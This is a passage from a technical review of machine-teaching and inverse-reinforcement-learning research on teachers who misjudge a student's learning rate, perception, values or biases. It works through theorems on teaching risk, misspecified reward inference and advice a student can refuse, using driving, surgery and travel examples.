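| 2 | 76% | 93% |
| 3 | 44% | 86% |
| 4 | 17% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 62% |

After five examples, the teacher believes she has reached her 5% target and stops, but the student is still wrong 62% of the time and needs five more. Her mistake compounds with every example, so after five it has grown to a factor of 32. A smaller overestimate can leave a student with a firmer initial belief just as wrong, because the teacher then needs more examples and the mistake compounds more times.

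Underestimating the learning rate wastes time instead. Theorem 2 shows that the teacher may give as many examples as a fully informed teacher would need for an almost perfect student. The extra examples do no harm in this model, because an example never lowers the score of the right rule. A teacher who knows only a range for η should therefore plan for the slowest student in that range, just as one who is unsure of θ should plan for the lowest adherence.

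Devidze and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a wrong learning rate causes failure. The teacher may choose less useful examples, or she may stop at the wrong time because she relies on her own estimate of the student's progress. The second reason accounted for most of the failures in their simulations, where the student had 67 rules to choose from and had to tell moths from butterflies in 160 images. They propose measuring the student's real progress and stopping when he reaches the target. In the case above, a short test after the fifth example would have revealed the problem.

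Both theorems and this remedy concern average error. A test protects the student from a teacher who stops far too early, but it can't rule out a rare mistake, just as the 100 left turns at the mountain pass couldn't.

### A fixed plan against regular questions

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, show how much a fixed plan can lose even when the student only has to learn one number. Their student starts with a guess μ₀ and combines it with an example x to get a new estimate:

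$$\mu_1 = \frac{\tau_0\,\mu_0 + \tau x}{\tau_0+\tau}$$

Here τ₀ measures how firmly the learner holds his first guess, and τ is the weight he gives to one example. If the teacher knows all of this, a single exaggerated example is enough to correct the guess. Suppose a car needs 70 metres to stop, the learner thinks it needs 50, and he gives his guess and the example equal weight. The teacher shows him a 90-metre example, and he settles on 70.

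The same trick does harm if she is wrong about his guess. If he already believes 70 but she thinks he believes 90, she will show him 50 and move his estimate down to 60, so he will start braking ten metres too late. She then believes he has reached the target and shows him only true cases of 70 metres. His error shrinks in proportion to 1/(n + 1), where n is the total number of examples, and is still two metres after nine examples in total. Melo and colleagues find the same slow recovery when the teacher misjudges how firmly he holds his guess, or when he updates his estimate by a somewhat different method.

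Melo and colleagues' solution is for the teacher to ask the student for his current estimate before each example. In one simulation, four examples with questions reduced the error as much as 20 without them. They also tried this with 62 engineering students, who had to learn the average rent of a flat in an unnamed American city. The program that asked questions throughout did significantly better than one that used only the first three answers and then followed a fixed plan. The fixed plan's results were closer to those of randomly chosen rents.

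These results concern only the size of the student's error, so overestimating the stopping distance counts as much as underestimating it, although only underestimating causes collisions. The rates also describe the student's error after many examples, so they don't limit what happens if he drives between lessons.

Dasgupta and colleagues show that a fixed plan can fail much more badly when the teacher doesn't know what kind of rule the student uses. Suppose he judges gaps by one of k features, but she doesn't know which. If she knew, two examples would be enough. Dasgupta and colleagues construct 2k cases in which each feature has its own pair of borderline examples. If she leaves out an example, a student who relies on its feature can agree with everything she has shown him and still get the missing case wrong. A teacher who chooses all her examples in advance must therefore show him all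 2k.

They prove that questions can greatly reduce this number. In each round of their method, the teacher tests the student on every case and gives more weight to those that he gets wrong. A case becomes a teaching example when its weight passes a randomly chosen threshold, so the cases that he repeatedly gets wrong are the most likely to come up. The expected number of examples is at most

$$\bigl(1 + t\log_2(2|X|)\bigr)\,\bigl(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)\bigr)$$

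where t is the number that a fully informed teacher would need, |X| is the number of cases, |H| is the number of rules that the student might consider, and δ is the chance that the method takes longer than promised. For a student who uses a cutoff on 10,000 cases, with t = 2 and δ = 0.1, this is about 340 examples instead of 10,000. The teacher needs only an upper limit on |H| and no list of the rules themselves.

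The method ends only when the student gets every case on the list right, so unlike the other results so far, this one covers harmful states as well as average error. It requires inspecting the student's policy from the outside. In each of up to 28 rounds, the student must reveal what he would do in all 10,000 cases. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that this suits machines better than people. The student must also accept every example permanently, which is equivalent to full adherence.

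They also show that the teacher can't avoid this much testing. Suppose the student may be following the correct rule in every case but one, and the teacher doesn't know which. She must test or teach every case, because she can't infer from his right answers in some cases that he will be right in the rest. If there are 10,000 cases and the exception is equally likely to be any of them, a student who has one still has a 1% chance of passing tests on 9,900 of them. His one mistake may be fatal even though his average error is only 0.01%, which would meet almost any target.

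Teachers tend to settle for good average accuracy when perfect accuracy would take too long. In an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, Dasgupta and colleagues stopped teaching the program once its accuracy was within one percentage point of what it would have reached with the full set. This took only 4,445 examples, but the stopping rule does not depend on which digits the program still misreads.

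Sometimes the correct rule is not among those the student can form, so the teacher can aim only for the best available approximation. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) studies this case and proves better bounds for students who move smoothly from one rule to a similar one, or who choose at random among the rules that fit the examples. But the best approximation will get some cases wrong, and these may include dangerous ones unless the teacher's measure of quality singles those out.

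### Students who perceive things differently

A teacher may also be wrong about what the student sees in an example. Devidze and colleagues study a teacher who describes each example slightly differently from the student. They prove an upper limit on the student's average error that holds if small changes in the description alter few of any rule's answers and the student doesn't discard rules at the first counterexample. This limit can be very weak. In the butterfly task, where all 67 rules start with equal scores, an error of one percentage point in the teacher's estimates of how often each rule fails raises the limit by at least 67 percentage points. But teaching stayed reliable in their simulations when they shifted the images' features at random.

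Larger differences need not matter if the student loses no information. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a student that uses entirely different features from the teacher's, though every distinction captured by one set of features is also captured by the other. The teacher knows how the student updates its rule after each example but can't see the rule itself, so she infers it from the student's answers to an exam. If the answers are numbers, she needs only as many well-chosen questions as she has features, and can then find the rule by solving a system of linear equations. She can then try out each example on this "virtual learner", a copy of the student's rule expressed in her own features, before giving it to the student.

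The teacher uses an exam to recover the student's hidden rule from its answers. If the answers are yes-or-no, she can recover the rule only approximately, and she must also know the overall size of the student's internal weights, which such answers don't reveal. She may have to repeat the exam in every round, but one exam at the start is enough if her description of the examples and the student's preserve the same distances and angles. Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the student approaches the target faster than it would with random examples. This guarantee doesn't cover harmful states, and it depends on the exam and on the assumption that the student can perceive everything the teacher can.

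### Teaching risk

A student who perceives less than the teacher can match her behaviour in every respect he can perceive and still act quite differently. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) measures this danger with a quantity called the teaching risk. In this paper, the teacher demonstrates a policy instead of suggesting single actions, and the student tries to infer from the demonstration how to behave.

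Each state s has a list of features φ(s), and its reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights w\* scaled to length 1. The student sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may merge features or drop them. Suppose driving has two features, progress and closeness to cyclists, with weights 0.6 and −0.8. A student who never notices cyclists has the matrix A = (1 0), which keeps the first feature and discards the second.

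For any policy π, let μ(π) be the expected discounted total of each feature. The return of the policy is then the weighted sum of these totals. If two policies differ only by a vector v that A turns into zero, the student can't tell them apart. The teaching risk is the largest effect on the reward that such a hidden difference of length 1 can have:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} \langle w^*, v\rangle$$

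where ⟨w\*, v⟩ is the sum of the entries of v multiplied by their weights. For the learner who misses cyclists, ρ is 0.8. For one who notices cyclists but has no sense of progress, it is 0.6, and for one who sees both it is 0.

Haug and colleagues use this to limit how far the student's return can fall short of the teacher's. If the feature totals of the two policies, as the student sees them, differ by less than ε, then

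$$|\text{difference in return}| < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w^*)\cdot D$$

Here D is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales a difference that lies entirely in directions the student can see. The first term comes from imperfect copying and shrinks as the student practises. The second comes from what he can't see, so practice doesn't reduce it. With ρ = 0.8 and D = 10, a student whose copy looks perfect to him may still lose up to 8 points.

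The bound is on the difference in return, so it applies to safety only if the reward function measures only harm. In that case, the teaching risk is 0 when the student can perceive what makes a state harmful and 1 when he can perceive no part of it. When the risk is 1, the bound is no tighter than one that holds for any two policies.

Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with a row of five cells whose rewards, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The student starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. He can steer normally, but when he compares his behaviour with a demonstration, he can tell only how often each visits the middle cell. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between cells 4 and 5. The worst is its mirror image, which goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both visit the middle cell equally often, so the student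 cannot tell them apart.

A more modest demonstration would go to the middle cell and then alternate between cells 3 and 4. The student may again learn the mirror image, but he then only alternates between cells 3 and 2. The long-run average rewards per step are as follows.

| Demonstration | Student learns it correctly | Student learns its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy (cells 4 and 5) | 0.75 | −0.75 |
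| Modest policy (cells 3 and 4) | 0.25 | −0.25 |

If the student is equally likely to learn either version, both demonstrations give an average of 0, so the modest one is better only in its worst case. This matters most when the worst case is a harmful state. If there were a cliff in cell 1, a student who misread the best demonstration would walk over it, but one who misread the modest demonstration would never enter that cell.

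The teacher must know what the student sees to choose the modest demonstration, and Haug and colleagues assume that she knows A exactly. If she wrongly thinks he can see all five cells, she will demonstrate the best policy, and he may learn the worst one. If he can see everything but she thinks he can't, she will give the modest demonstration, and he will earn 0.5 points less per step than he could have. She doesn't need to know his policy or how he learns, but A is still internal to the student, and his behaviour in safe places may not reveal it.

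A better solution is to show the student what he is missing. The teacher can point out the cyclists to a person, or install another sensor in a machine, which adds a row to A. At each step, Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds the available feature that reduces the teaching risk most. They tested it in a grid with a few valuable cells and a few obstacles that carry a penalty. In most of 100 trials, the first feature it chose was one of these cells or obstacles. Students in their experiments often did well despite a high teaching risk, which suggests that the bound is pessimistic.

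Missing features may also affect whether the student follows advice. Haug and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the student will see the truly best policy as inferior under every reward function he can express in the features he sees. A student who can refuse advice may therefore reject good advice because he can't see the reason for it, as a learner might ignore advice to wait if he hasn't noticed a cyclist.

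### When more corrections make things worse

Repeated correction doesn't solve this problem and may add to it. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that learn from a teacher program with more information than they have. In one example, a coin lies in one of three closed boxes. The teacher knows which one and goes straight to it, while the student sees only three identical boxes. Over many trials, the teacher's corrections send the student to different boxes from positions that look the same to it. A student that imitates all the corrections wavers between the boxes instead of searching them one by one.

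The effect on safety can be worse than the average error suggests. Suppose a driving instructor tells her student to wait whenever she sees a cyclist in the mirror, which happens at one junction in ten, and to go at the other nine. If the student never looks in the mirror, all ten junctions look alike to him. If he learns the most common instruction, he will always go. His average error will be only 10%, but he will be wrong at every junction with a cyclist.

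Kim and colleagues argue that DAgger, a widely used method that collects corrections in all the states the student visits, increases this kind of error with every round. Their formula for the increase can't hold indefinitely. It adds roughly 1/t in round t, so the total grows without limit, but a student guessing among three equally likely boxes is wrong on average at most two times in three. The underlying point holds without the formula, because no number of conflicting corrections can supply the missing information.

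Kim and colleagues propose asking for corrections only in critical states, which the student reaches but the teacher never visited. A separate program finds these states by learning to tell the student's recorded behaviour from the teacher's, so this part of the method requires no access to the student's internals. But the program can find a critical state only after the student has reached it, which is acceptable in a simulation or where the student can recover, but too late if the state itself is harmful. Their analysis concerns the student's expected performance and sets no limit on harm during training.

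### Teachers that avoid what the student can't copy

The teacher can also change her own behaviour to suit what the student perceives. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, train a teacher program to stay away from states where the student can't imitate it. Their starting point is a known bound, by which the student's return can fall short of the teacher's only to the extent that their actions differ in the states that the teacher visits. Other researchers reduce this difference by changing the student. Messikommer and colleagues change the teacher as well, by giving it the objective

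$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s),\ \pi_S(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where π_T and π_S are the policies of the teacher and the student, and D_KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are in a state. It is zero when they are identical. The teacher therefore pays a penalty wherever the student would act differently, and it learns to prefer routes on which the two agree.

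The test used a maze with a safe path through lava. The teacher can tell the path from the lava, but the student sees both only as occupied cells. An ordinary teacher took the short cut through the maze, and students that tried to copy it failed to reach the goal. With the penalty, the teacher learned to go around the maze, and the student followed it successfully in every test run. As with the long road in the mountain example, the teacher gives up a better route because the student can't follow it safely.

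The penalty produced similar changes in simulated robots. A drone learned to point its camera in the direction of flight so that the student, which had only the camera image, could see the obstacles ahead. A robot arm learned to open a drawer without blocking the camera's view of the handle. The student opened the drawer in 77% to 95% of trials, depending on the weight of the penalty, compared with 61% when the teacher took no account of the student. The drone task remained much harder for the student, which succeeded in 46% of flights with the penalty and 38% without it. Every teacher succeeded in more than 98% of flights.

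All of these results concern return or success rates, and avoiding lava was not a separate requirement. Stepping into lava ended the attempt but deducted only 0.1 points, while reaching the goal earned 10. The teacher kept the student out of the lava because the two disagreed about what to do inside the maze. If they had agreed on an unsafe action there, the penalty for disagreement would have been zero.

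The method's safety also depends on access to the student's policy. Messikommer and colleagues train the teacher and student together, and a third network learns from the student's internal activations to predict what the student would do in each state the teacher visits. A driving instructor can't see a learner's internal activations. She could guess what he will do instead, but she would then be relying on her model of him in the situations where she has observed him least. A simulated student can step into lava as often as training requires, and the teacher learns from those mistakes to avoid it.

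## Formal results: when the teacher has the wrong model of what the student values

So far the teacher has known which states are harmful. When harm depends on the student's own values, she must first work out what they are, and often her only evidence is his behavior.

Suppose a surgeon advises a singer with a small growth in his throat. An operation would add years to his life but permanently change his voice, and he keeps declining it. His refusals fit two explanations. He may care more about his voice than about the extra years, in which case the operation leads to the state he most wants to avoid, and the surgeon should stop recommending it. Or he may want the extra years but be too frightened of surgery to act on that wish, in which case the harmful state by his own standard is an early death, and she should keep trying to persuade him.

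This problem is harder to resolve than the one at the mountain pass, where the teacher didn't know what the student would do but could have found out from one visit without advice. The surgeon could know exactly what the singer would do in every situation and still not know what he wants.

### The same behaviour fits any values

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair explains the observed policy π if

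$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even if an observer knows the student's policy π completely, behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Here are four explanations of the singer's refusals.

| What he values | How he chooses | Is the operation good by his standard? |
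|---|---|---|
| His voice above extra years | He picks what he values most | No |
| Extra years above his voice | Fear of surgery decides for him | Yes |
| Nothing | He declines out of habit | It makes no difference |
| The exact opposite of the first row | He picks what he values least | Yes |

The surgeon could try to separate the first two explanations by offering the operation under local anaesthetic. If he still declines, that rules out fear of a general anaesthetic as the reason, but not fear of all surgery. Whatever test she tries next, some bias would produce the same result. She could also ask him, but his answer would be another piece of behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

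Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last two rows, even though they look absurd. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. "He declines out of habit" is hardly more complex than the policy, so it is one of the simplest explanations. The fourth row differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. The two rows are therefore almost equally simple, and a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a man who loves his voice from one who hates it and always acts against his own wishes.

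The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that an accurate account of human biases needs a lot of detail and that people disagree about which choices are irrational. The problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

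The possible loss is large when a machine acts on someone's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the return an agent loses by not following the best policy. If the machine knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible. A teacher, unlike such a machine, can say nothing and leave the student as he was, but if the singer is merely frightened, her silence leaves him to die early.

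### What else could reveal his values

Using a measure of simplicity other than program length may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann found that "he declines out of habit" still does well on measures that also count running time, since it takes no longer to run than the policy does. Others suggested to them that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the absurd explanations above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to allow others, such as one that explains half of the choices by habit and the other half by a made-up reward.

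Another reply is to look inside the agent. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice stays in the hand. She could be trying to win money, having judged from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her, or trying to flatter Bob by letting him win, having judged from his confidence that he can. Her action is the same either way, but if Alice were a program, her code would show whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. This works only if whoever reads the code knows what each part stands for, and a teacher who can't see inside the student can't use it at all.

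The most practical reply is that people infer each other's values every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not derive from observation alone, such as which wishes are common and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. The surgeon can reasonably dismiss the idea that the singer hates his voice. But to decide whether he is moved by love of singing or fear of surgery, she needs a more detailed assumption about how his values lead to his choices, and the quality of her advice will depend on that assumption.

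### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Most methods assume that the student is rational apart from random slips. One common version is Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here Q\* is the Q-value when the student acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably he picks the better action. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he gets closer to always picking the better action.

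In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in such assumptions are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward function has exactly the same best policies as the true one. They assume unlimited data, so their results cover the errors that remain however long the teacher watches.

If the teacher assumes that the student always acts optimally, no error is harmless in this sense. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the teacher still infers the right optimal policies for any student who takes every action at least occasionally and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. The assumption therefore allows for many patterns of random slips but not for a systematic bias. For example, if a singer wants the operation but declines it nine times in ten, the teacher will conclude that he prefers to keep his voice.

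Neither assumption is robust to an error about the student's discount factor or about how the world responds to his actions, and neither is a third common assumption, called maximal causal entropy. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, because researchers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to harm. A student is repeatedly offered 5 points of pleasure now in exchange for a permanent illness 20 years later. He rates the harm of the illness at 40 points, but his discount factor is 0.9 a year, so today it counts for only 40 × 0.9²⁰, or about 4.9. This nearly equals the pleasure, so he accepts about half of the offers. The teacher correctly takes β to be 0.1 but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.99. She thinks he is equally likely to rate the harm at 5 or 40. By her calculation, he would accept 52%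 of the offers if he rated it at 5, but only 6% if he rated it at 40.

If he accepts five of the first ten offers, she will favour the wrong value by more than 1,800 to 1, whereas a teacher with the right discount factor would favour the true value by only about 1.3 to 1. After 20 offers, of which he accepts ten, her odds on the wrong value will be more than 3 million to 1, so watching longer makes her more confident in her error. If a drug then offers 10 points of pleasure but causes the same illness at once, she will recommend it as a gain of 5, although it is a loss of 30 by the student's own standard.

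### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate (2022) treat a reward function as either right or wrong, so their results don't show whether a small error in the assumption causes only a small error in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers to this question.

The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a student whose policy is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest that the set of possible rewards allows. Every action in the record is also the one this student was most likely to take. The proof changes his probabilities only at the recorded actions. These occupy so little of the range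 of possible angles that the overall policy hardly changes, but they are the only actions the teacher has seen.

Hong and colleagues consider such a student contrived. Their encouraging result requires the true and assumed policies to be "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters w, which are the numbers that describe what the student values. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. The expected error then has a limit proportional to the error in the model:

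$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde w - w^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s),\ \tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. The right side contains the average difference between the student's true policy π\* and the assumed policy, over the states he visits. The constant c measures how strongly his choices depend on his values. Halving the average error in the model halves the limit on the squared distance, so better models of people should lead to better inferences. Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the inferred reward in tests with simulated grids, a spacecraft-landing game, and some data from real players.

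The condition is stricter than it sounds because Hong and colleagues apply it to every action in every state, so each choice must carry some information about every reward parameter. A teacher who has only seen a learner driver choose between quiet streets has learned nothing about how much he would mind running over a dog, so the bound doesn't cover the value that matters most. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

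In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) raise a different objection, that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Suppose a student values two outcomes at 0.01 and −0.01, and the teacher infers −0.01 and 0.01. The distance is tiny, but her advice will be the opposite of what he wants. If she had inferred 100 and −100, the distance would be huge, but her advice would be right. They also criticise the assumption, usually false, that only one reward function fits the data best.

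They instead use a measure that first removes differences between the reward functions that never affect the ranking of policies, then puts both functions on the same scale. The distance is 0 when the two rank all policies the same way, and 1 when one is the negative of the other. They use this measure to derive exact conditions for the error to stay below a chosen level, and conclude that very mild errors in the assumed behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

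Both groups accept that a bad case always exists, but they disagree mainly about how much weight to give it. If a teacher advises many students on ordinary matters, Hong and colleagues' average may be the better guide. The average is less reassuring when one mistaken inference can lead to permanent harm.

### Students with limits of their own

A teacher may know what is worth achieving but not what the student refuses to do. Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, give the example of a cook who shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. As in Haug and colleagues' work on teaching risk, the teacher demonstrates a policy, and the student tries to visit each kind of state as often as that policy does. But this student also has constraints, and if the demonstration breaks them, he matches it as closely as they allow.

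The test is a grid containing stars worth 1 point and pluses worth 0.9. The best policy is to go to a star and stay there, but some students avoid certain coloured cells near the stars. In a simplified version, suppose a student will spend at most a tenth of his time at stars. If the teacher demonstrates staying at a star, the student will spend a tenth of his time there and none at pluses, because she never showed him those. He will then average 0.1 points per step. If she instead demonstrates spending a tenth of the time at stars and the rest at pluses, he can copy her exactly and average 0.91.

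In the full experiment, Tschiatschek and colleagues averaged students' rewards over ten random grids and found a similar gap between a teacher who ignored the constraints and one who knew them. These students were somewhat more flexible, and could break a constraint if they took a penalty.

| Student | Teacher ignores constraints | Teacher knows constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 7.99 | 8.00 |
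| Two kinds of place to avoid | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Four | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Five | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Six | 0.00 | 1.30 |

Tschiatschek and colleagues state, without proof, that a teacher who doesn't know the student's constraints and gets no feedback can generally do no better than ignore them. This can apply only to a teacher with little idea of what the student might avoid. In the simplified version, for example, a teacher who thinks there is an even chance that the student avoids stars does better to demonstrate pluses. Pluses give 0.9 in both cases, while stars give an average of 0.55, because the student earns either 1 or 0.1. A teacher who knows the likely constraints can choose a demonstration that satisfies them all, although this wastes reward if the student has few of them.

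Feedback lets her avoid that waste. In Tschiatschek and colleagues' first adaptive method, the teacher starts by demonstrating the policy that would be best if the student had no constraints. She compares what he does with what she showed him to find a direction in which he won't go further. She then rules out everything beyond that point and demonstrates the best policy that remains. In the simplified version, she would demonstrate stars, see him spend only a tenth of his time on them, and switch to the demonstration worth 0.91. The method ends when he matches her demonstration to within a margin ε, and Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that his reward is then within ε of the best his constraints allow. For m linear constraints and d kinds of rewarding feature, the number of rounds is at most of the order of m^d.

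In the second method, the teacher starts from whatever the student did last and demonstrates a slightly more rewarding version of it. The student's reward rises in every round, as long as the teacher can find such a demonstration. In simulations, both methods did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints. They did significantly better than a teacher who ignored all constraints and one who cautiously assumed all six applied. The first method's performance dropped slightly in later rounds because the programs only approximated the student's response.

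In both methods the student treats his constraints as absolute, so a bad demonstration can lower his reward but never makes him break them. But this protection comes from the student, and it works only if he recognises the states he wants to avoid. The teacher also needs to see his complete behaviour after every round and know how he responds to a demonstration he can't accept.

### Advice for a student with unknown values and biases

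De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, let the teacher be uncertain about both the student's reward function and his biases. They call their method AI-advised decision-making. The student is someone like an architect designing a house for a new client. He knows good work when he sees it but can't write his aims as a formula, and he has never solved this exact problem. The teacher must therefore learn what he wants while helping him.

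The teacher knows how the world works and has a list of possible students, each with reward parameters ω and bias parameters b. For each of them, her student model predicts the probability π̂ of every action a that he might take in state s after hearing the suggestion a′. She updates her beliefs about both sets of parameters together:

$$\Pr(\omega, b \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \Pr(\omega, b)\,\prod_t \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, a'_t;\, b, \omega)$$

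Updating them together matters because a refusal may have either cause. Suppose a tourist has an even chance of liking museums and, independently, an even chance of refusing anything far from his planned route. He turns down a distant museum. A teacher who ignores the possible bias will conclude that he dislikes museums, while one who allows for it will still see a one in three chance that he likes them. If he then accepts a museum near his route, she can infer that he likes museums and refused the first because it was far away. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the list of possible biases is itself a normative assumption.

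The teacher chooses her advice by running hundreds of thousands of short simulations. In each one, she draws a possible student from her current beliefs, tries a sequence of suggestions on him, and records the reward as that student would measure it. She then gives the suggestion with the highest average reward. A suggestion that different students would respond to differently has extra value, because the response will improve her later advice. This method is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a standard way to plan several moves ahead by sampling possible futures.

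The student model has two steps. The student first thinks of an action a by himself, usually a good one. He then compares it with the advice a′ and switches with probability

$$\Pr(a \to a') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[\hat Q(a') - \hat Q(a)]}}$$

where Q̂ is the student's own estimate of the Q-value, including any mistakes caused by his biases. He is therefore more likely to follow advice the better it looks to him, which replaces the fixed adherence level with one that depends on the suggestion.

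### Two experiments with advice

In the first experiment, simulated tourists planned a day trip by choosing among 100 places to visit. Each had his own interests and tolerance for admission charges. All judged by eye how a change would affect their route, and about half also refused to consider adding any place more than 500 metres from it. De Peuter and Kaski compared advice with methods that learn the tourist's wishes, either by watching him or by asking him to compare trips, and then plan the trip for him.

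Advice was slower at first, because the tourist had to make every change himself. Over 75 runs, advice led to significantly better trips than all the alternatives from the 18th interaction. A version in which the teacher could also change the plan directly was ahead from the eighth. After two interactions, the teacher could tell with 95% accuracy whether a tourist had the 500-metre bias. Teachers who assumed that every tourist had it, or that none did, produced significantly worse trips after 11 interactions.

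The second experiment simulated a manager who decides how much of three products to make over 50 periods. Unsold stock costs money to store, and running out drives customers away. The manager replaces the uncertain demand with a single figure, which is too high if he is an optimist and too low if he is a pessimist. These are the average total rewards over 20 runs, with standard errors between about 8 and 12.

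| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Program takes some decisions and leaves others to him | 163.1 |
| Program watches him, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice, with some decisions automated | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Program that knows the true reward function | 187.6 |

Advice alone did significantly better than all the methods that lacked the true reward function, and came close to the program that had it. Mistaken assumptions about the manager's bias made the results only slightly worse. The total was 179.9 when the teacher assumed every manager was an optimist, 175.5 when it assumed no bias, and 173.3 when it assumed every manager was a pessimist. All three still did far better than the manager alone.

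These small losses don't contradict Skalse and Abate's warnings. The mistaken teachers had one number wrong in their student model, but the rest was correct because the same model generated the students' behaviour. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that their experiments didn't cover errors in the student model itself, and that a perfect model of a person is unlikely. The experiments also measured average reward in tasks without harmful states, where a tourist can remove a dull museum from his plan and a manager who makes too many croissants loses some money.

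### Does the right to refuse make advice safe?

De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice is safer than automation because the student can reject a bad suggestion. This is a serious argument, since the student knows his own values and makes the final decision. In the drug example, the teacher is almost certain that the student would gain from the drug. But the student sees a loss of 30, and under De Peuter and Kaski's switching rule he accepts her advice less than 5% of the time, even at β = 0.1. By refusing, he corrects an error that she could not have corrected by watching him.

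Under the same rule, this protection has a limit. Suppose a suggestion is 2 units worse than what the student planned to do. He may judge this correctly, or he may wrongly think the suggestion is 1 unit better.

| How the student sees the advice | Follows it at β = 1 | Follows it at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units worse (correct) | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit better (mistaken) | 73% | 95% |

A student with a higher β acts more consistently on his own estimate, which makes him safer when the estimate is right and puts him in more danger when it is wrong. Rejecting the teacher's advice therefore protects him only when his own estimate is right.

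The singer knows how much his voice matters to him, but that isn't enough for sound judgement, because he depends on the surgeon to tell him how the operation would change his voice. If she wrongly tells him that the change will be slight, he may accept the operation because he trusts her on the facts. People often seek advice on matters they can't judge for themselves.

A student who follows the switching rule is good at refusing large expected losses but much worse at refusing a small chance of disaster, even when his estimates are perfect. Suppose a suggestion brings a gain of 1 point in 99 cases out of 100 and a permanent loss of 150 in the other. Its expected value is about −0.5 compared with doing nothing. Because this difference is small, the student accepts the suggestion 38% of the time at β = 1 and 18% of the time at β = 3.

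The protection also depends on whether the teacher and student make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of her suggestions are 2 units worse than his own idea. If he always sees this correctly, at β = 1 he will follow bad advice in about 1.2% of cases. If they both mistakenly think those suggestions are 1 unit better than his idea, the figure is 7.3%. They could easily share this mistake if they learned from the same source, or if he learned from her.

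The simulated students in De Peuter and Kaski's experiments were good at rejecting bad advice because they were modelled that way. In the day-trip experiment, β was ten times as high when a tourist compared his idea with the teacher's as when he thought of his own. De Peuter and Kaski justify the separate value by arguing that comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them. That is plausible, but trials with people are needed to show whether they reject bad advice as reliably.

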